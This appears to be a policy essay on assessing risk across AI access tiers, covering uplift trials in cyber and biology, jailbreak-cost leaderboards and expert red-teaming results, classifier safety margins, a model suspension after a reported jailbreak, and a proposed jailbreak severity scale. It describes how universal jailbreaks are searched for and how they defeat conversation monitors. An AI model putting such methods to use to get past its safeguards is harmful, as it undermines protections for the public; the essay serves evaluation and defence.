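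Yu and colleagues also ran the assistant on its own. It scored 76, more than the average person using it, but it never got past the internet-facing part of the network, while 65% of the people using it did. They often told it what to try next or stopped it from pursuing something. Someone looking only at the score would have concluded that the human added nothing. The choice of outcome matters because a real intruder gains more from reaching the internal network than from a few more findings in the outer part. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because it rests on one autonomous run.

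The study was also limited to one network and one AI setup. Its participants already had some experience of penetration testing, so it provides little evidence of what a complete beginner could do. Yu and colleagues chose the DeepSeek model partly because it rarely interrupted authorised testing with refusals. The gain might have been much smaller with a public model that refused more often, even if that model were more capable.

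The largest trial in biology found much less. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. They worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

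Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis planned after the trial and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

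The trial is better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but so few did that the trial lost most of its statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Even so, the result is very different from the benchmark results. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Studies of work on paper or on a computer had also found large gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with access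 to AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus from genetic material.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that text conveys badly. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models also frequently gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The 2025 result therefore probably understates how much today's models would help a novice if bad advice was a large part of the problem, but it may be a better guide to them if the main obstacle was hands-on skill.

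Both trials compared people using AI with people who had none, rather than one access tier with another. A tier's baseline should include the public and open-weight models people could use instead. To find out what Daybreak Red adds, researchers would have to give one group Red, another the public model and a third the best open-weight model, and set all three the same task. The differences would probably be smaller than those between AI and no AI, so the trial would need more participants. As a rule of thumb, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people.

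## Measuring how well a tier's limits hold

A public tier often runs the same model as a restricted one, with safeguards that block some of its abilities. If the safeguards fail, the public gets those abilities too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for one such pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes Fable's cyber safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

Jailbreaks no longer weaken a model enough to give much protection against misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the same attack solved 10.0% of the tasks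 at first, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Nearly all the protection came from the safeguards, but the 0% score is little evidence of how well they would stop an attack that OpenAI didn't already know about.

A ranking needs to estimate how much effort different users would need to get past each tier's limits, because whether the limits can be broken at all doesn't distinguish one tier from another. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested up to late 2025, but some took much more effort than others. In two tests six months apart, both on requests about biological weapons, AISI needed 10 minutes of expert time for one model and more than seven hours for the other.

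### The FAR.AI leaderboard

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tried to estimate that cost in dollars. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

The researchers collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from public sources. A program drew 1,000 combinations of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer picked another 500. Each field had 72 harmful requests. Half were technical questions with little legitimate use, and half stated an obviously harmful aim. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it got a harmful, relevant and specific answer to at least 75% of a field's requests.

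Running every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so the team tested them in stages. Each combination was first tried on eight requests in a field. Those that succeeded on at least four were tried on 24 new requests, and those that succeeded on at least half of these were run on the full set of 72.

Other AI models graded the answers. People checked 600 of the answers, and the models' grades matched theirs 89.0% of the time. The models wrongly counted 2.3% of harmless answers as successful jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real ones, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than the count.

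| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000, if one exists |

The average is the amount spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. It counts minor variants of one jailbreak as if they were separate discoveries, and an attacker needs only one that works. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what a thrifty attacker would pay to find and confirm a single jailbreak:

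cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and one combination in 20 is universal. The attacker tests each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. A fifth of the combinations survive, and each of those needs another 95 attempts before the attacker can be confident it is reliable. The average is therefore 8 + (0.2 × 95) = 27 attempts per combination, and the total cost is 27 × 20 × $0.05 = $27. These numbers are invented, apart from the eight and the 95. The full formula gives a higher cost if the successful combinations resemble one another, because the attacker is then looking for one weakness instead of several.

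| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

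Estimates of what it costs to break a model's safeguards depend heavily on the method. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok in the cyber field at $24, while the estimate for a single confirmed jailbreak is $206. In the technical results, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one of the five fields, but the announcement describes it as the cost of an attack that worked in every field. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

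Unlike the other figures, $14,200 is an estimated lower bound. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than three in 1,000 would. An attacker drawing at random would then need more than 330 combinations on average, and testing 330 would cost an estimated $14,200. The figure is the same wherever the search found nothing, including biology on Grok, so it reflects the size of the search and can't show whether Fable 5 or Sol is harder to break.

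The ranking looks solid. Timm and colleagues varied the thresholds and the attacker's procedure, and Grok remained the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, at every setting. The dollar amounts are much less certain. Timm and colleagues assumed the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit and counted only the price of the queries, leaving out the attacker's working time and any accounts lost to bans. They also didn't check whether the answers were correct.

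A company's barrier can be strong in one field and weak in another. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3, and none were for Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the newer model did no better, and sometimes did worse. AISI had noticed the same unevenness in earlier models, with biology usually the best defended. It also found almost no correlation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. A ranking should therefore score a public tier's barrier separately for each field, and shouldn't assume that a newer model has a better barrier.

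FAR.AI concludes that security across the industry depends on the weakest leading model an attacker can reach, because an attacker refused by one model will try another. That holds only if the weakest model is also good at the task. Breaking Grok for a couple of hundred dollars gives an attacker Grok's abilities, but Fable 5's safeguards still restrict access to whatever Fable can do that Grok can't. A model that is cheap to break counts toward the baseline at nearly its full ability, almost as if its developer had released it without safeguards.

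### What expert attackers found

The two companies that did best on the leaderboard look much worse in AISI's results. In April, AISI's testers developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to Digital Watch, it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including those in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

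OpenAI says the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, often within hours. Some allowed long agentic tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak before launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

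Fable 5 has also been jailbroken. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own report that AISI jailbroke it within hours for single exchanges and within days for multi-step agentic work. CNAS does not call that jailbreak universal, and at the end of June Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal one for the model.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or Sol in 1,500 attempts, while AISI found universal jailbreaks in an afternoon. Both results can be correct because the two groups simulated different attackers.

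The biggest difference is probably skill. FAR.AI prepared its attacks in advance and never adjusted them in response to a model's answers. It left out adaptive methods because they were too expensive to run at that scale, but noted that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. AISI's testers are specialists who can study a failure and try something else. At an invented rate of $150 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost $900, far less than $14,200. The two figures are consistent because the $14,200 applies only to somebody who draws combinations at random from FAR.AI's pool.

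AISI also had information about GPT-5.6 that criminals lack. OpenAI gave the testers the exact wording of its policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and its classifiers' label for each attempt in real time. An outsider has to infer all this from refusals, while risking a ban. Giving testers this access is a sensible way to find weaknesses before criminals do, but it makes AISI's "hours" a poor estimate of how long a criminal would need.

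The two groups also tested different versions. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 in the week of 29 June, two months after AISI did. It tested Sol in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had dealt with the jailbreaks AISI reported. OpenAI's repairs may explain some of the difference.

The strength of the barrier depends on who is trying to get past it. FAR.AI's figure is more informative about an opportunist who copies techniques from a forum, and by that measure the public tiers of Fable 5 and Sol were well protected in July. AISI's results are the better guide for a state or a well-funded criminal group. A worst-case estimate should assume that such a group can get past Sol's cyber safeguards, at least for a time.

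None of these tests measured how long an attacker could keep misusing the model, which matters as much as how quickly they got past its limits. On a hosted tier, the company can patch a jailbreak, and OpenAI also reviews accounts for suspicious patterns across conversations. A jailbreak that takes a week to find and lasts a day is much less useful to an attacker than one that lasts for months.

### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

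OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work on only a single task, because serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would make slow progress and attract attention.

On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6% of the cyber cases and 94.8% of the biology cases. If each miss were independent, the chance of getting five harmful cyber requests past the monitor in a row would be about 0.194⁵, or one in 3,600. But misses aren't independent when an attacker has a universal jailbreak. Once it has worked on one request, it will probably work on the next, so the attacker can get all five through.

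This is also why the number of steps matters. A jailbreak that gets a single answer from a chat window is a smaller problem than one that lets an agent work for hours. AISI's results for GPT-5.6 included jailbreaking of the longer, agentic kind.

### The safety margin

A company can make its barrier harder to get through by blocking more requests than it needs to. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this extra blocking a safety margin. The classifier blocks harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and some that are probably harmless, so only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

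Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 (plainly safe) to 100 (plainly dangerous), and that real harm starts at 70. With the limit at 60, a disguise that makes requests look 20 points safer would get everything up to 80 past the classifier, including some of what the company most wants to block. With the limit at 40, the same disguise works only up to 60. The user has still jailbroken the model, strictly speaking, but has only gained access to requests that weren't harmful in the first place. (The scores are invented, and real classifiers are less orderly.)

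The drawback is that honest requests scoring between 40 and 60 are now blocked too. For Fable 5, these come mostly from people doing ordinary security work. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6. It accepted that this would inconvenience some legitimate users, and it lets them retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

With a margin in place, the existence of a jailbreak is weak evidence of danger. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which usually reach only into the margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. It considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor. Anthropic has an interest in that judgement because it drew the boundary itself. Outsiders can't easily check the judgement, since they can see that the model answered but not where Anthropic had placed the request.

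### The suspension of Fable 5

The distinction became important within days of Anthropic releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Almost immediately, a hacker announced a jailbreak, which Anthropic said wasn't a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A more consequential report came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

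The report reached US officials. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS notes that the US had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

The government explained little in public. It described the problem as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. CNAS also says that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken the model. Anthropic replied at the time that the government had only "verbal evidence" of a potential jailbreak, and that the jailbreak was narrow.

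It is unclear why the order also covered Mythos 5. The report concerned the safeguards on Fable 5, and the vetted defenders who used Mythos 5 already had its cyber safeguards lifted. One possible reason is that the two share a model, so officials who doubted that Anthropic could control one may have doubted that it could control the other. A suspected weakness in the public tier thus led to both tiers losing access. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which had gone two weeks without it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* says these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure.

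Anthropic spent those two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. It gave the tasks in Amazon's report to weaker models and found that many of them, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models and had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

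This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave an attacker nothing new, but it is weaker evidence about the technique. A method that gets a model to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones, and repeating only the easy tasks on other models can't rule that out. Anthropic may well be right that the technique was narrow, but the comparison with weaker models doesn't establish it. Officials who had to decide on 12 June had less evidence, because nobody had run the comparison yet.

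Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often, so it is hard to judge whether the trade was worth it. If the technique gave attackers nothing new, many programmers got a worse product for a very small reduction in risk. The benefit may have been mostly political, since the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. Researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extraordinarily strong.

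By September Anthropic had relaxed some of the limits. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, although the safety margin was still wide because the new model was more capable. Fable 5.1 also lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities. Less than three months after the suspension, the public could do much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to do, but could not get exploits.

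### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic published a draft in early July, written with partners from Project Glasswing. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak gets points on four axes:

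- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models. The top score of 4 requires output at the level of a domain expert, or a large saving of time for such experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth:** how many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on. A technique that works on one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
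- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept secret can score zero.

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills. A jailbreak might require expert prompting but give expert-level help with hacking, or the reverse. Unreliable output also lowers the gain, because if it takes an expert to tell which answers are right, the attacker still has to supply that expertise.

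If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the points add up to a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a new and critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix was likely soon, or if combining it with another known jailbreak made it much more dangerous.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples from the ends of the CJS scale. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack, of a kind found in common tutorials, as CJS-0.

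The Log4Shell example shows how the baseline affects the result. In December 2021, a jailbreak that found the flaw would have had a high capability gain. If it found only this flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth, lowering its total, but assessors could then have raised its level because the flaw was new, critical and present in a vast amount of software. Today, every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak has no capability gain and is rated CJS-0.

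By this reasoning, the technique in Amazon's report would probably also be CJS-0, if Anthropic's tests on weaker models fairly reflect what the technique could do.

A moving baseline is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it complicates ranking tiers because each strong model that another company releases lowers the scores of jailbreaks everywhere. In June, a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given attackers abilities they could hardly get elsewhere. By December, they could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, so for attacks of that kind the same jailbreak should now score lower on capability gain. The attacks would still do just as much damage. Because the score measures only what Fable 5 adds, a government worried about total damage needs a second measure.

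Adding up the axes causes a different problem, because techniques that pose very different risks can get the same total. If each axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, a secret technique that releases a model's full range of expert hacking ability but takes great skill to use could score 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 8. A well-known trick that gives novices slight help with a few tasks could score 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8. The first would be very useful to an intelligence agency, while the second would do only minor harm. Assessors can rank the first above the second, but then the ranking depends on their judgement and not on the scale.

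Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposed scale with three systems that security teams already use for software flaws. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely somebody is to exploit it soon, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it. Anthropic's scale combines severity and likelihood in a single number. Separate scores would be better for comparing tiers, because capability gain and breadth mostly affect how bad the worst case is, while ease and discoverability affect how many people will try.

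CNAS proposed its own four axes a few days before Anthropic's draft appeared. Three roughly match Anthropic's: how universal the jailbreak is, how dangerous the abilities it unlocks are, and how widely it could spread. The fourth is depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or extended work by an agent. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, which seems a gap, given how much agentic work matters in cyberattacks.

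The more important difference is who scores the jailbreaks. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and match the response to the result, from a simple patch to withdrawing the model from the public. Under Anthropic's draft, a finding of zero capability gain ends the assessment, and the developer is usually the first to run the tests for capability gain. The developer has an interest in finding zero gain, but it also knows its model best, so the practical solution is probably for the developer to score first and somebody else to check.

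Anthropic has begun to use the scale's terms. Its September system card reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. That doesn't rule out jailbreaks one level down, which are still rated high on the scale.

A scale can only score jailbreaks that someone reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies, although companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, which depends on such channels.) Anthropic opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 when the model returned in July. Until most companies have something similar, the public record will overrepresent jailbreaks found by groups with good contacts, such as AISI and Amazon, and contain much less about those that attackers keep to themselves.

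## Capabilities that are riskier together

A harmful project with several necessary steps fails if any one of them fails. Help with one step may therefore add little risk while another step is nearly impossible, but a lot once that other step becomes easy. This matters for access tiers because a tier usually adds several things at once, such as knowledge, tools, longer unattended work and fewer refusals.

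Two capabilities are complements if together they add more risk than the sum of what each adds alone. They are substitutes if they add less, usually because either one would have been enough, and independent if they add the same amount. Their interaction is the combined added risk minus the sum of their separate risks.

### An example with two steps

Suppose an attack has two independent steps, and an unaided attacker has a 10% chance of completing each (the numbers are invented). The chance of completing both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If a model raises the chance at only one step to 90%, overall success rises to 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. If it raises both chances to 90%, overall success rises to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

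Each kind of help alone adds 8 percentage points to an attacker's 1% chance of success, so testing them separately would show two small risks. If the effects simply added up, an attacker with both would succeed 1 + 8 + 8 = 17% of the time. The actual figure is 81%, and the other 64 points come from the interaction.

Now suppose that both kinds of help are for the first step. Either one raises that step's chance of success to 90%, and having both is no better than having one. The second step's chance stays at 10%, so the attacker succeeds 9% of the time with one kind of help or both.

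| Help | Success if the two are complements | Success if they are substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 1% |
| Either one alone | 9% | 9% |
| Both | 81% | 9% |
| Both, if the effects simply added up | 17% | 17% |
| Interaction | +64 points | −8 points |

Independent capabilities tend to serve separate projects, so their risks tend to add. Suppose one capability raises the chance that a fraud succeeds from 10% to 90%, and another does the same for an unrelated break-in. The expected number of successes is 0.2 with neither capability. Either one alone raises it by 0.8, to 1.0, and both together raise it by 1.6, to 1.8.

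The size of an interaction depends on whether it is measured in ratios or percentage points. In the example with complements, each kind of help multiplies the chance of success by nine, whether or not the attacker has the other, so someone who compared ratios would find no interaction. Percentage points are the better scale here because the damage depends on how many attacks succeed.

The same help also benefits some attackers more than others. An attacker who succeeds at the second step 90% of the time but at the first only 10% of the time has a 9% chance of completing both. If the model raises their success rate on the first step to 90%, that chance rises to 81%. A tier that looks safe in a trial with novices could therefore be quite dangerous when used by someone who already has half the skills.

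Real attackers can also retry a failed step if they can tell that it failed. A step they are likely to fail is a much stronger barrier when failure is expensive or hard to notice, as it often is in a laboratory.

### A chain of eight steps

In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to biology. They divided a dual-use protein-design project into eight steps, all done on a computer, and tested 15 models. Seven refused everything. The other eight attempted each step ten times, and the researchers gave them the correct results of earlier steps where needed. Multiplying a model's success rates across the steps estimates its chance of completing the whole project.

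Gemini 3 Pro got full marks every time on four steps and succeeded 60%, 50%, 30% and 30% of the time on the other four. Multiplying these rates gives about a 2.7% chance of completing all eight. Raising one of the two 30% steps to 100% would increase that chance to 9%, and raising both would increase it to 30%. The gain from raising both is about 15 percentage points larger than the two separate gains added together. Improving any of the four steps the model had already mastered would add nothing, even if its benchmark score rose.

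Claude Sonnet 4 did better than Gemini on the final step but never got full marks on one of the middle steps, so its estimated chance of completing the whole project is zero. That is probably too low, because it averaged about half marks on that middle step, and a partly correct answer might be good enough in practice. The estimates also assume that the steps are independent, and they are based on only ten attempts per step.

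Cai and colleagues also gave three of their tasks to human experts. The models wrote more complete plans than the experts (0.88 out of 1 for the two best models overall, 0.55 for the experts). But experts who had used such design software before scored 0.94 at running it, higher than any model's overall average. People and models may therefore complement each other here, though the study didn't test them working together.

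### Knowledge and tools

Bengio and colleagues note that general-purpose agents can now operate specialised biology tools, which makes those tools accessible to less skilled users. How much the tools add is harder to measure, because testing an interaction between two capabilities properly requires four versions of a system: one with neither capability, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both. Most evaluations include only one or two of these versions.

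The largest recent comparison is *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which asked 15 models to propose changes to proteins in 30 hazardous scenarios. It scored the proposals against existing laboratory measurements, so no proteins had to be made. A score of zero means the proposals were no riskier than the average change in the data, and one unit is a standard deviation. The models averaged 0.359 without tools and 0.475 with six specialised tools and up to four rounds of revision.

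The share of proposals in the riskiest tenth rose only modestly, from 21.4% to 23.5%. The tools may not have caused all of the increase, because the models with tools also had more rounds to revise their work. Wang and colleagues tested the extra rounds without tools, but the results were too noisy to separate the two effects.

Models with lower initial scores tended to gain more from tools. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose by 0.207 from 0.276, while Claude Opus 5 rose by only 0.004 from 0.378. This suggests that tools partly substitute for a model's own skill, in which case giving good tools to a mediocre model would add more risk than giving them to an excellent one. The evidence is weak, though, because the correlation of −0.42 could be chance with only 15 models, and a model that scored low at first through bad luck would tend to improve anyway. Tools can also mislead models, as in one scenario where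 they didn't measure the property that mattered and two models' proposals got clearly worse.

*BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026) compared a biology model alone with an agent built on the same model. On questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful for biological and chemical weapons, the model answered 74.6% correctly and the agent 78.5%. The agent corrected nearly half of the model's errors, so on roughly 8% of all questions it must have been wrong where the model alone was right. These questions tested knowledge, and tools presumably matter more for carrying out tasks.

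In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), agents with tools outscored the median human expert on three linked tasks in molecular biology, one of which was programming a laboratory robot. In a separate experiment with a real robot, a model's scripts assembled DNA correctly in all three attempts, after a person relayed the error messages to the model. Liu and colleagues think this feedback explains why the model did better with the real robot than in simulation. They didn't test the agents without tools, so the results don't show how much the model and the tools each contribute.

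In cybersecurity, *Incalmo* (2025) describes a system that lets a model plan an attack in broad steps and passes the details to specialised programs. Without the system, leading models were largely unable to attack networks of several machines. A model using it reached the critical data in 37 of 40 test networks, and even small models succeeded in most of them. The system mattered more than model size. It therefore complemented a basic ability to plan, but was closer to a substitute for a larger model.

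*APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that attacks a deliberately vulnerable practice machine, using all four combinations of two extra components. One component corrects commands that the model recalls incorrectly, and the other records what the agent has already tried. The agent succeeded in 38 of 70 runs with neither component, 46 with one of them, 50 with the other, and 59 with both. Adding the separate gains of 8 and 12 runs to the original 38 gives 58, so the interaction between the components accounted for one extra success, or about 1.4 percentage points.

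The two components look independent, perhaps because they fix different mistakes and the agent could often succeed without either. But 70 runs per version is too few to be sure. By a rough calculation, chance alone could shift the measured interaction by about 20 points in either direction. Measuring an interaction takes many more runs than measuring a single effect because the errors in all four results add up.

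Tools had a large effect where models could do almost nothing without them and a small effect where models were already competent, so this evidence does not support a general rule that tools multiply risk. Access to the tools can also be the bottleneck. *Building Barricades* (2026), a November study of AI-assisted toxin design, found that models could produce plausible designs for a limited set of well-studied toxins, but named the scarcity of openly available design tools as a leading barrier. An access tier that bundled such tools with a capable model would remove that barrier for everyone in that tier.

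### Skill and long unattended work

Small improvements in reliability matter greatly over a long series of steps. An attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, takes 32 steps. An agent that completed each step 95% of the time and could not retry failed steps would finish 19% of its attacks. At 98% per step, it would finish 52%. Skill and the ability to work unattended for long periods should therefore each make the other riskier, since an error-prone agent gains little from being allowed to work longer.

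The evidence mostly supports the idea that a model's ability and its token budget are complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and the security firm Irregular let models work for much longer than usual. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones. AISI couldn't say exactly how much of this was due to the models and how much to the software around them, and results from METR suggest that the pattern may not hold for all software engineering.

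AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results from May 2026 for a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview. With budgets of up to 100 million tokens, it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a second network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI thinks performance would probably keep improving with larger budgets.

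An evaluation with a tight budget can understate the risk of a tier that lets agents run for days. The cost is unlikely to deter an attacker. At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60.

A company could limit unattended work on tiers where it has removed other safeguards. The limit would slow long projects more than prevent them, since a user could continue in a new session but would have to keep coming back to start one. It would also hinder defenders, who need long runs to search large codebases.

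### Willingness and ability

An attacker gets working help only if the model both agrees to a request and succeeds at it, so compliance and skill are complements, like the two steps in the example. GPT-6 Cyber increased both in OpenAI's Daybreak Red tier, so comparing it with a lower tier on only one would understate the difference.

Claude Fable 5 refused 87 of the 90 biology requests that Wang and colleagues made, while five models from Chinese developers refused none. On the three requests it answered, Fable 5 scored 0.754, well above the average for all models. Three answers prove very little, but they fit the idea that a strict tier can hold back a lot of skill. Lifting the refusals on a model like this would add more risk than lifting them on a weaker model.

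Refusing one necessary step would be enough to stop a project if no other model could do that step. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every request on the most obviously dangerous of the three tasks, though they seldom or never refused to program the robot. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight models refused few requests or none.

### Combinations across fields

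In their September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares rate biological capabilities by how ability, accessibility and possible consequences interact, and argue that a rating depends on context. They rate protein design as a moderate risk by itself, but a higher one if the user can also have DNA made, works inside a trusted institution, or has an agent that acts autonomously. They rate automated laboratory work as high risk, mainly because of its autonomy.

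Chan and colleagues call the ratings a heuristic, not a validated scoring system, and they don't estimate how much risk each combination adds. Their reasoning fits the laboratory trial in which AI gave novices little measurable help with physical work. If hands-on skill is what limits novices, better designs won't help them much, but they could help someone who already has a laboratory and knows how to use it. Chan and colleagues expect people with basic university training to gain more than complete novices because the training lets them ask better questions and judge the answers, while specialists would mostly gain speed.

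Developers can deal with risky combinations by unlocking one field and keeping the safeguards in others, as Anthropic planned to do in its biology programme.

Restricting one capability can greatly reduce the chance of completing a harmful project that needs several. Suppose a project has three steps, and a model raises the chance of success at each from 10% to 90%. With all three capabilities unlocked, the user succeeds 73% of the time. If the company restricts one of them, that falls to 8%. An approved biologist who wanted to break into another laboratory's computers to steal its data would get help with the biology but not the break-in. The restriction also rarely hinders legitimate users, because few biologists need to write exploits.

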